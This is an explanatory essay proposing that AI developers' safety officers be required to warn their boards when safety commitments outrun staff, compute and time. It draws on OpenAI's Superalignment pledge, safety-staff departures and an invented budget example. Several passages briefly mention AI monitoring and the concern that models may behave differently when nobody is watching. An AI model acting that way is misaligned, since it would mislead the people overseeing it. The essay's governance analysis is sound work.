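# The duty of AI safety officers to warn when safety commitments exceed resources

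## What does it mean to warn that safety commitments exceed resources?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for far less. OpenAI had published nothing that required anyone to tell the board about the refusals.

A duty to warn would fill that gap by requiring the person who runs a company's safety work to report, to a named body and within a set time, when the resources for that work won't cover the company's safety commitments. Resources here means staff, computing power, money, time and access to information. Safety commitments are stated promises to the public, a regulator or the board to do safety work or meet some safety condition.

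### What developers promise, and what the promises use up

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Definitions of this group vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed one in June 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The proposal would cover only a handful of firms and has no legal force.

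These companies make most of their commitments in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they test for severe risks and which safeguards they apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have followed. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, compared the twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve promise safeguards on the models they release. Eleven promise to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine commit to when or how often they will test, and eight set conditions for halting development.

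Keeping safety commitments takes money, people and time. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs specialists to write the tasks, computing power to run the model on them many times, engineers who know how to draw out its full ability, and time with the model before release. Safeguards cost more as the number of customers grows. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, automatic filters check prompts and answers in real time, slower filters that need more computing power check them again afterwards, and staff retrain the filters when somebody finds a way round them. The plan's security measures range from two-person approval for access to the model's weights to physical sweeps for listening devices. These measures require money and staff, and they also slow down the researchers who have to work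 under them.

Monitoring and research are harder to budget. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that February, describes plans to log all of the company's critical development activity, have AI search the logs for trouble, and "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, describes similar measures: sealed-off environments for models under research, alignment tests, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, protection against misuse after release, and a process for incidents.

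Time is probably the resource outsiders forget most easily. A safety team with more money can buy chips and hire people, but it can't add weeks between the end of training and a launch date that someone else has fixed. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that demands on safety were rising because the company was training models much faster and release cycles had shrunk, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that new models could arrive so quickly that it may lack the time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

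### Who holds the role

There is no standard title for the person who should notice all this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. On whether the framework provides for a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was zero. Anthropic alone described such a post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something adjacent. (The scores measure documents. A company can employ a safety chief whom its framework never mentions, and OpenAI employs several people who might qualify.)

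These are the latest reported holders, for a reader in December 2026:

- Head of safety systems, OpenAI: Saachi Jain, on an interim basis since July 2026. She replaced Johannes Heidecke, who left after two years in the post, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported.
- Vice president of research and safety, OpenAI: Mia Glaese, who took this new post in the same reshuffle and to whom Jain and the safety teams report.
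- Head of preparedness, OpenAI: Dylan Scandinaro, whose arrival from Anthropic early in 2026 is the subject of The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The post survived the July changes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.
- Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic: Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish in 2024 by the account of the trade site AI Productivity.
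- Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft: Natasha Crampton, who held the title in 2025.

Some of these entries may be out of date. Jain's is the most likely to have changed, because OpenAI was looking for a permanent head when it appointed her. The entries for Kaplan and Crampton use the oldest information. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI in autumn 2026 and called for nuclear-level safeguards, doesn't belong on the list because, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he had led transparency work on the safety team.

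### The five parts of the duty

Here, "safety officer" means the most senior person accountable for a developer's safety work, whatever their job title. The duty to warn has five parts.

1. Who warns: the safety officer, by name.
2. What triggers the warning: a resource shortfall, meaning the amount by which the resources needed to keep the commitments exceed those allocated for a period.
3. Who must hear it: a body that can change either the budget or the promise, ideally a board safety committee whose members are independent of management.
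4. By when: within a fixed number of days after the officer finds the shortfall. A signed statement at regular intervals on whether resources suffice (an adequacy statement) backs this up, so that nobody can mistake silence for good news.
5. What the hearer must do: answer in writing, and either supply the resources, change the commitment openly, or hold back the work that the commitment covers.

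The duty to warn applies as soon as the safety commitments need more of any one resource over a period than the company has allocated. Each resource counts separately, so a surplus of money doesn't make up for a shortage of time.

Suppose a framework promises a full round of tests before each release, each round takes twelve people four weeks, and the company plans five releases in the next six months. The tests would require 240 person-weeks. A team of eight has 208 person-weeks in that time, before holidays. Anyone could calculate the shortfall of at least 32 person-weeks on the day the company set its release calendar, months before the team skipped its first test.

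That gap in time is the reason for the duty, and existing rules tend to fall short there. The closest thing to a duty to warn in a published framework is probably in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the July 2026 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer's tasks include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", so there is a designated person and a standard of a sort. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, and prompt notice when a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. But those reports concern breaches of the policy. An officer who can see in March that the tests due in August lack staff has no breach to report yet, unless the officer reads "sufficient resources" as a requirement the company is already failing to meet. The officer may read it that way, but the governance section doesn't require that reading or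 specify what the board must do if warned.

OpenAI first has to settle who should give the warning. Glaese, Jain and Scandinaro could each reasonably be considered the safety officer based on their titles, and each could reasonably assume that one of the others had spoken to the board. A duty assigned to "safety leadership" in general would probably lead them to make that assumption, so it has to name one of them.

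### What the duty is easily confused with

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, usually by choice and outside the normal chain of command. Anthropic's reporting process is a fair example. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously or under their own names, they can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the officer's own chain of command, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Reporting is voluntary, whereas an officer with a duty to warn breaches it by staying silent. The subject matter also differs, since a shortfall needn't involve wrongdoing. It can arise because a shipment of chips comes late or two senior engineers leave in the same month. Robinson's warning was even less like the kind a safety officer would owe, because he resigned and wrote an essay for The Atlantic, a step most employees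 will never take.

Stop authority is the power to halt or delay a training run, internal use or release. Anthropic's officer has some of it, through a say in approving development and deployment decisions. An officer who has this power but no duty to warn may let a thinly tested model go out because they judged it tolerable, without telling anyone how thin the testing was. An officer may also be obliged to warn but unable to stop anything, and then depends entirely on what the board does next. Even a strong veto does little to fix a staffing problem, because it is used when a model is ready for a decision, and by then it is too late to hire the people who should have spent the previous months testing it.

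In practice, the most important mistake to avoid is confusing such a warning with a report that a model is dangerous. Developers already publish a good deal about the dangers of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues, among many other claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) is low. Whether the teams behind these findings had enough people and time is a separate question, since a well-staffed team may find an alarming model and an overstretched one may find nothing wrong. The policy's list of what such a report must contain doesn't mention staffing or time, although a catch-all for other material considerations could cover them.

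A reader can't tell how far to trust the statement "We found no dangerous capability" without knowing how much effort went into looking.

### Two hard cases

Some commitments are too vague for an officer to estimate the resources they require. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development, and that companies often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic states that it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. Doing so next year could take nothing if competitors do little, or it could take a great deal, so an officer could not honestly put a figure on *N*.

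Compare a goal that Anthropic set the same month. It would build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters, at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such holes) put together. It set a target date of January 1, 2027 and said that a written comparison of the two sets of findings would settle whether it had succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on October 6, 2026. Even this was a research problem, and Anthropic claimed only moderate confidence at the outset, so a budget for it would have been a range. A range is enough to compare with an allocation. (Anthropic calls such goals public goals and says they are not hard commitments. They still count as safety commitments in the sense used here, since the company states in public what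 it will do and by when.)

If the duty covered only commitments whose cost can be estimated, the easiest way to avoid a warning would be to write vaguer commitments. So the definition also needs to include reporting any commitment whose cost the officer can't estimate. The officer would tell the board which promises have no cost estimate and how the safety team is interpreting them, and the board would have to accept that interpretation or supply another. This wouldn't make the promises any clearer to the public, but somebody with authority over the budget would have agreed to what they mean.

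The other hard case is a team that meets every deadline by running shallower tests, so its schedule shows no shortfall. Anthropic reported something close to this in its review of its first year under its own policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The missing techniques included best-of-N (sampling many answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before it answers). Without them, a test can underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropic judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low.

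The missing techniques are more worrying than the three-day delay. Anyone checking dates would have flagged the delay, but by Anthropic's account it allowed better tests. The company later acknowledged that the three-month interval had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations rather than fuller ones, and it lengthened the interval to six months. This was a shortfall of time, and Anthropic closed it by publicly changing its commitment and explaining why. That is a legitimate way to close a shortfall, though it won't always be the right one.

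So *N* has to mean the resources needed to test as deeply as the commitment implies, and a team can't lower it by testing less. This is workable where the framework states a depth, but often it doesn't. In METR's comparison, nine companies commit to when they will test, but only seven of them, all except Magic and Naver, also commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. At Magic and Naver, a quick, weak test on the right day would keep the written promise, and an officer who wanted to warn the board would first have to persuade it that the promise meant something more.

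## Where have AI developers promised more safety work than they resourced?

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team specified a percentage, so it should have been easier to check than a promise to test well. Outsiders also know more about what the company supplied here than in most cases, but most of that knowledge comes from people who spoke to a reporter anonymously, and OpenAI now interprets the promise differently than they did.

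The evidence on staff, testing time and other developers is thinner. Showing a resource shortfall means knowing what the commitment required and what the company allocated. Outsiders seldom know both, and often know only that somebody senior left unhappy.

### The Superalignment pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the company's pledge of resources in two ways. Near the top, OpenAI says it is starting the team and dedicating 20% of the compute (computing power) it has secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the same 20%, over four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence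 alignment", calls the team its chief research bet, and says it expects many teams to contribute. Read alone, the first wording suggests that the compute was for the new team, but the second leaves room for other teams to use some of it.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024), Fortune's AI editor, spoke to about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team drew its compute from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of them said there were no clear metrics for calculating the 20%, so the team couldn't tell whether to expect equal yearly shares or small amounts followed by a very large share in the fourth year.

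OpenAI researchers with a new project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips beyond their allocation. The Superalignment team asked repeatedly, and its superiors routinely said no. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't reply to Kahn.

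One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The public had no way of knowing which experiments had not been run, and the team looked productive from outside. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one.

By then the team had also lost its best advocate, Sutskever. As a member of OpenAI's board, he voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never went back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Kahn's sources said that he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving, and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win the argument over compute.

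Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after the failed firing. One disputed this and said the team had faced the problems from the start. The two accounts may be compatible, since a shortage can begin early and then worsen, but they point to different faults. If the trouble began in November, the team's budget depended on one man's standing with the chief executive. If it began in July, a co-founder with a seat on the board couldn't get the company to act on a promise it had just made, and a head of safety without that position would probably have done no better.

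Leike resigned days after Sutskever left. In posts on X on May 17, 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to products. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered the posts the same day. According to Kahn, Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team, which had lasted a little over ten months, and moving them elsewhere in the company.

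Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike. They described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply don't mention compute.

### What OpenAI says it promised

A few months later, OpenAI wrote to US senators that it had always meant the 20% for safety efforts across the company, that the commitment ran over several years, and that it was keeping it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it mentioned many teams. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety work in general. Stopping ChatGPT from writing malware, for instance, would be hard to count as part of that. If the commitment ran over several years, OpenAI also can't have broken it before July 2027, whatever it gave the team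 in the first year.

OpenAI could settle most of this question by publishing how much of the pledged 20% of compute it has used and on what. Its interpretation of the pledge doesn't explain why it refused extra chips to the team it had called its chief bet, although there could be an innocent reason, such as a chip shortage that affected everyone.

According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team's allocation was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If the percentage counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller, because older chips do less work. The investigation drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The figure can't come from Amodei's notes, because he left OpenAI about two years before the pledge. It is also unclear from the summary whether the percentage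 is a share of everything OpenAI had in early 2024 or of what it had secured by July 2023. Because OpenAI kept buying chips, 1% of the first would be more than 1% of the second.

When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance to the senators, though one representative's remark is weak evidence of how a company uses its chips. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". OpenAI may well be meeting its 20% commitment if safety-adjacent work counts, but the commitment would then mean very little.

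The claim that the Superalignment team was short of compute is a well-supported allegation. Kahn had several sources who agreed on the main point, the team's co-head made the same complaint under his own name, and The New Yorker's figure is consistent with both. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity, but their anonymity makes the claims harder to check. Even if the shortage was real, OpenAI could argue from the pledge's wording that it didn't break the pledge.

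### Whether the board knew

Kahn reports no warning to the board about compute. But a warning might have seemed redundant for the first four months or so, because Sutskever sat on the board and co-led the team. If the one dissenting source is right about when the trouble began, at least one board member knew about it firsthand.

Sutskever took a different complaint to other directors in 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an article in The Atlantic, reports that he told three of them he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work.) Directors who heard that had to decide whether they trusted the chief executive. Nothing in the digest suggests that anyone also asked them to decide whether a team should get the chips the company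 had announced for it, a smaller question that a board can answer without firing anyone.

Each quarterly budget would have been a natural time for a safety officer to raise the shortfall. OpenAI would have held about three budget rounds between making the pledge and breaking up the team, and after each one an officer could have recorded what the team had asked for, what it got, and how much of the promised 20% remained to be delivered. Leike's account came out in public posts after he had resigned, when the company was about to break up the team.

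Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-member board, according to The Information. An officer who wanted to report that leadership had refused a request for chips would have been reporting it to a committee that included Altman, the chief executive.

The Information also reported that several AI safety experts defended the reorganisation, saying that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along. They may be right, but their argument is about where safety researchers should work, not how much compute they should get.

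### Counting the people

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate of the staff losses by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He said that summer that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He described people "individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout. Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman, so Kokotajlo's account isn't the only evidence of the drop. But Kokotajlo had been gone for four months, and he said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. Later that year, OpenAI also broke up its AGI readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left.

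A team can fall short because people leave, even if nobody cuts its budget. But OpenAI hadn't promised any particular number of safety researchers, so the shortfall here is inferred from the fact that the company still had its commitments on superintelligence but only about half the people. Goldman doesn't report that anyone took the matter to the board.

Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who think that fears of AI threatening humanity are overblown and that AGI is decades away. On that view, the loss would hardly matter. If they are right, OpenAI should have publicly withdrawn its promise rather than keep it on the website while the people meant to fulfil it left.

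In 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist tried to count safety staff across several companies, in a piece that Mint carried. The companies declined to supply figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, a little over 3% of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

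Anthropic accounted for 119 of the estimated 373. It objected that the estimate "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because the company spreads safety work across all its key teams. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. All three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give a better one. xAI didn't reply.

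The companies have a point about the method. A crawl misses safety researchers who keep no public profile and engineers who spend half the week on safeguards under some other title. Other choices inflated the count. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and even people who take part in bug bounties, who may not be employees, and it defined safety broadly, from alignment research to preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It isn't clear whether the net result is an undercount or an overcount. If Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety workers, the true share would be around 10%.

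It's also unclear what share would be enough. The column mentions that roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, at a company of about 4,000, and that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page set of principles for its Claude models. The columnist offers these as signs of how little the companies invest in work they advertise, but they could equally be signs that headcount is a poor guide to what a task needs. A headcount like this gives a rough figure for what the companies have allocated but not for what their commitments require, so any shortfall is again an inference. An officer inside one of these companies could make a much better estimate in an afternoon from the staff list and the release calendar.

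### Time before release

Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy provides the clearest evidence of a shortage of time. The company admitted that some evaluations had been late or incomplete, although the shortfalls were small. Such disclosure comes after the event, so a board that first learned of the problem from the review could have changed only the next round of tests.

An early sign of time pressure at OpenAI came in 2023. According to Slashdot's digest, the directors learned of a breach in the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. The Atlantic listed the breach among the matters on which Altman hadn't been forthcoming with them, so they presumably didn't hear of it from him. The article also described Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". That allegation concerns haste and doesn't establish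 a shortage of resources, because a company can skip a review that it has ample staff and time to carry out.

By 2026, the fast pace of AI releases was no longer in dispute. In July, OpenAI's Mark Chen told staff that release cycles had shrunk. Safety teams can run out of time under those conditions, though Chen did not say that OpenAI's had.

In October, David Robinson wrote in his essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks the work needs. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That is an average of one launch every three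 and a half months over his time there.

Robinson attributed this to temperament. He argued that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence start out optimistic that they can solve problems as they arise, and that this optimism leads to OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when something goes wrong. He pointed to OpenAI's recent safety incidents, which followed a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks AI companies should draw on other fields' safety expertise and adopt safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, he wants new science that would show whether models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

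OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring models in real time to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The company had paused some of its training that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that it had also begun, on August 28, to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable released model. The reply addresses whether OpenAI slows down when it sees a danger, but part of Robinson's complaint is that a company moving this fast won't look carefully enough to see one.

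Robinson was well placed to judge because he led the writing of the reports that tell the public how OpenAI tested each model. But the press accounts of his essay quote no example of a test that was short of staff or time. The claim that OpenAI was short of time in 2026 is therefore an inference from the pace of releases, supported by Robinson's testimony. If his diagnosis is right, a larger team might not help much, because confident managers could schedule more launches. Neither The Indian Express nor Mint reports that he took his concerns to the board before he left.

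### Departures from Anthropic, and the other developers

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 9, 2026. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), though Mint's column quotes another line about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Those pressures could have been about budgets, deadlines or something else. Given his job, he would have been an obvious person to ask whether Anthropic's safeguards research had enough staff and compute, but the quoted parts of the letter don't address this.

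In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. According to Fortune, he said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors to the most advanced model than about safety. This allegation about priorities makes a shortage of resources more likely, but a company can put safety second and still fund everything it promised, particularly if it promised little. Neither resignation shows that anyone warned Anthropic's board.

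Reporters tend to group such departures together, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Entrepreneur's article on Sharma also covers Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the risk of ChatGPT manipulating its users. Hitzig objected to a product strategy, and more safety staff wouldn't have resolved her objection. The article also mentions two co-founders who quit xAI within 24 hours of each other. It ties their exits to a general tension between safety and revenue, but quotes neither co-founder on the subject.

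For Google DeepMind and xAI, the Glass.ai estimate roughly indicates staffing but can't show that either company fell short of a particular promise. Glass.ai didn't count Meta. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise, and half a dozen people then risked their jobs or shares to say what happened to it, so the fuller evidence about OpenAI doesn't show that it is the worst of the group. A developer that had promised only to take safety seriously, and whose staff kept quiet, could under-resource its safety team for years without reporters having a specific promise or staff account to check.

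## How could an officer tell that a safety plan is underfunded?

Someone with access to a developer's internal records can check a safety plan mostly by adding up the resources its commitments require and comparing the total with what is available. The hard part is estimating how much each commitment requires.

The method has five steps.

1. List every safety commitment that falls due in the period, usually a quarter.
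2. Give each one an owner and a test of completion.
3. Estimate the staff time, compute and calendar time that each one needs.
4. Total the needs for each resource and compare them with what the company has allocated.
5. State how far off the estimates could be.

### Making the list

An officer could start with METR's comparison of frameworks, which sorts the commitments into nine kinds. Tests and safeguards are hard to overlook, but all twelve developers also promise periodic updates to the framework and some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders. Somebody has to do that work too. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires staff to produce a Risk Report every three to six months and commission an outside review of procedures about once a year.

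According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the EU's code of practice asks developers to give their risk managers people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. That list doesn't include calendar time, so an officer who uses it to check a safety plan has to add that.

Completion tests cause more trouble than owners do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of achieving a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. If the list had 40 items, it would be unclear whether 25 was enough. An understaffed team could do the items that take the least work and leave the rest, so the officer would have to settle how many items are required, and which are essential, before estimating the goal's cost. In October 2026 Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of another goal, a prototype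 of its key work under extreme security. It added that it had not focused on matching physical controls, "in favor of other work". The disclosure was candid, but the test was so loose that the company could have called the goal achieved at several levels of spending.

Even an ordinary evaluation can lack a clear finishing point. Evaluators often give a model more and more compute until its score levels off, but METR (2026) points out that this rule is not well defined if the score never levels off. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) models could use per task. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the institute's estimate of the longest task that the best models could complete 80%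 of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14.

The completion test should therefore include a stopping rule, such as stopping once doubling the tokens adds less than one percentage point, and a plan in case the compute runs out first. Reaching that point won't always take much compute. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget.

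### An invented quarter

Suppose a safety department has forty staff. Over a 12-week quarter they have 480 person-weeks, or 408 after subtracting 15% for leave and overhead. The department has to evaluate three models at 90 person-weeks each, spend 100 on safeguards and 80 on monitoring, and reserve 50 for incidents. That adds up to 500 person-weeks, 92 more than it has. The same work needs 8.5 million GPU-hours (GPUs are chips used to train and run AI models), but the company has allocated only 6.0 million.

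Then the company decides to release a fourth model in the same quarter. This adds 90 person-weeks and 1.5 million GPU-hours, but nobody adjusts the budget.

| Plan | Resource | Needed | Allocated | Coverage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | Person-weeks | 500 | 408 | 82% | 92 |
| Three models | GPU-hours | 8.5 million | 6.0 million | 71% | 2.5 million |
| Four models | Person-weeks | 590 | 408 | 69% | 182 |
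| Four models | GPU-hours | 10.0 million | 6.0 million | 60% | 4.0 million |

Using the incident reserve would still leave the three-model plan 42 person-weeks short, and nobody would be free to respond when something goes wrong. Postponing one of the three models would nearly close the staffing gap, since the plan would then need 410 person-weeks and the department has 408. But if the postponed model would have used 1.5 million GPU-hours, like the fourth model, the plan would still be a million GPU-hours short.

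The officer therefore has to report each resource separately. If the company doubled the compute to 12 million GPU-hours, it would have 141% of the compute the three-model plan needs. Averaging that with the 82% for staff gives about 111%, which looks like a surplus, but the department would still be short 92 person-weeks. Money can pay for contractors and chips can run AI agents, so one resource can partly replace another. Each substitution takes time and supervision, though, and the plan should list it as a separate item with its own estimate.

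A safety plan can fail for lack of calendar time even if it has enough of everything else. An evaluation that takes 90 person-weeks occupies 15 people for six weeks. If the researchers hand over the finished model two weeks before launch, the same work would need 45 people, more than the whole department.

### How far off could it be?

Published figures suggest that the cost of an evaluation varies widely with the model tested and the software around it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, the hardest level of GAIA, a test of AI assistants, cost $1,265 to run on GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which different agent set-ups varied 33-fold in cost on identical tasks.

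Repeating a test to see whether the result holds multiplies the resources it needs. Hugging Face estimates that running a public leaderboard of nine models and nine benchmarks eight times instead of once would raise the cost from about $40,000 to about $320,000. Those sums are trivial for a frontier developer, but an officer who budgets for one run and needs eight has covered only an eighth of the need. The GPU-hours in the invented quarter are far above what public benchmarks use, so a real officer should replace them.

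The team also cannot easily shrink the tests. Researchers have cut the compute for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For benchmarks that test agents, which work through many steps per task, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even an accurate ranking would not be enough for a safety team, which has to know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

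Last year's budget is also a poor guide to what testing will cost. On cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the time a skilled person would take raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If the next model can attempt tasks ten times as long, testing it on them takes about five to ten times as many tokens. Cheaper tokens would offset some of the added cost, and AISI notes that the variation around the trend is large.

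Because the estimate is so uncertain, the officer should give the board a range. If an evaluation could take anywhere from 70 to 130 person-weeks, staff coverage in the three-model plan is between 66% and 93%, so the department is short of staff even if evaluations take the least time. The break-even point may be easier to discuss. The 408 person-weeks available would be enough only if each evaluation took about 59 or less. Directors who can't judge whether 90 person-weeks is the right estimate can ask whether any recent evaluation took as little as 59.

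### What a percentage promises

When a company promises money or chips, the wording can matter more than the percentage. Suppose a company's compute triples every year, and it promises safety work 5% of the first year's amount each year. Even if the company keeps that promise, safety's share of its current compute falls from 5% in the first year to 1.7%, 0.6% and then 0.2% in the fourth.

OpenAI's compute, measured by electrical capacity, roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the same pledge shrinks to 1.3% in the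 second year, 0.3% in the third and 0.08% in the fourth.

The team behind OpenAI's 20% pledge never learned, according to one of Kahn's sources, how the company would spread it over the four years. The possible readings are far apart. Call the first year's compute 100 units and let it triple annually:

- At 5 units a year, the team gets 20 units in all.
- At 20 units a year, it gets 80.
- At 20% of whatever the company has each year, it gets 800.

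The pledge covered compute secured "to date", which seems to rule out the last reading, though a casual reader could easily have understood the announcement that way. A back-loaded schedule would burden the company least. It could provide 2 units a year for three years and the remaining 14 in the fourth, when 14 units would be about half a percent of its compute. The team would eventually get its full 20 units, but it could do very little for the first three years.

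An officer can't budget for any of these commitments until someone specifies the base amount, the unit (chips, power, GPU-hours or dollars), the yearly schedule, and which teams' work counts. The officer should ask for these details before the commitments are announced.

### When to warn

A fixed ratio is the most obvious trigger for a warning. The officer can calculate it on the day the company sets the budget, with the whole quarter still ahead. But it depends on the officer's own estimates, and an officer who wants a bigger team has a reason to inflate them. With a threshold of 80%, the invented department's 82% for staff would not trigger a warning until the fourth model arrived, and managers would probably learn to budget for 81%. It seems better to set the threshold at 100% for each resource, since anything lower is a shortfall by definition, and let the board see from the range whether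 the figure is 98% or 71%.

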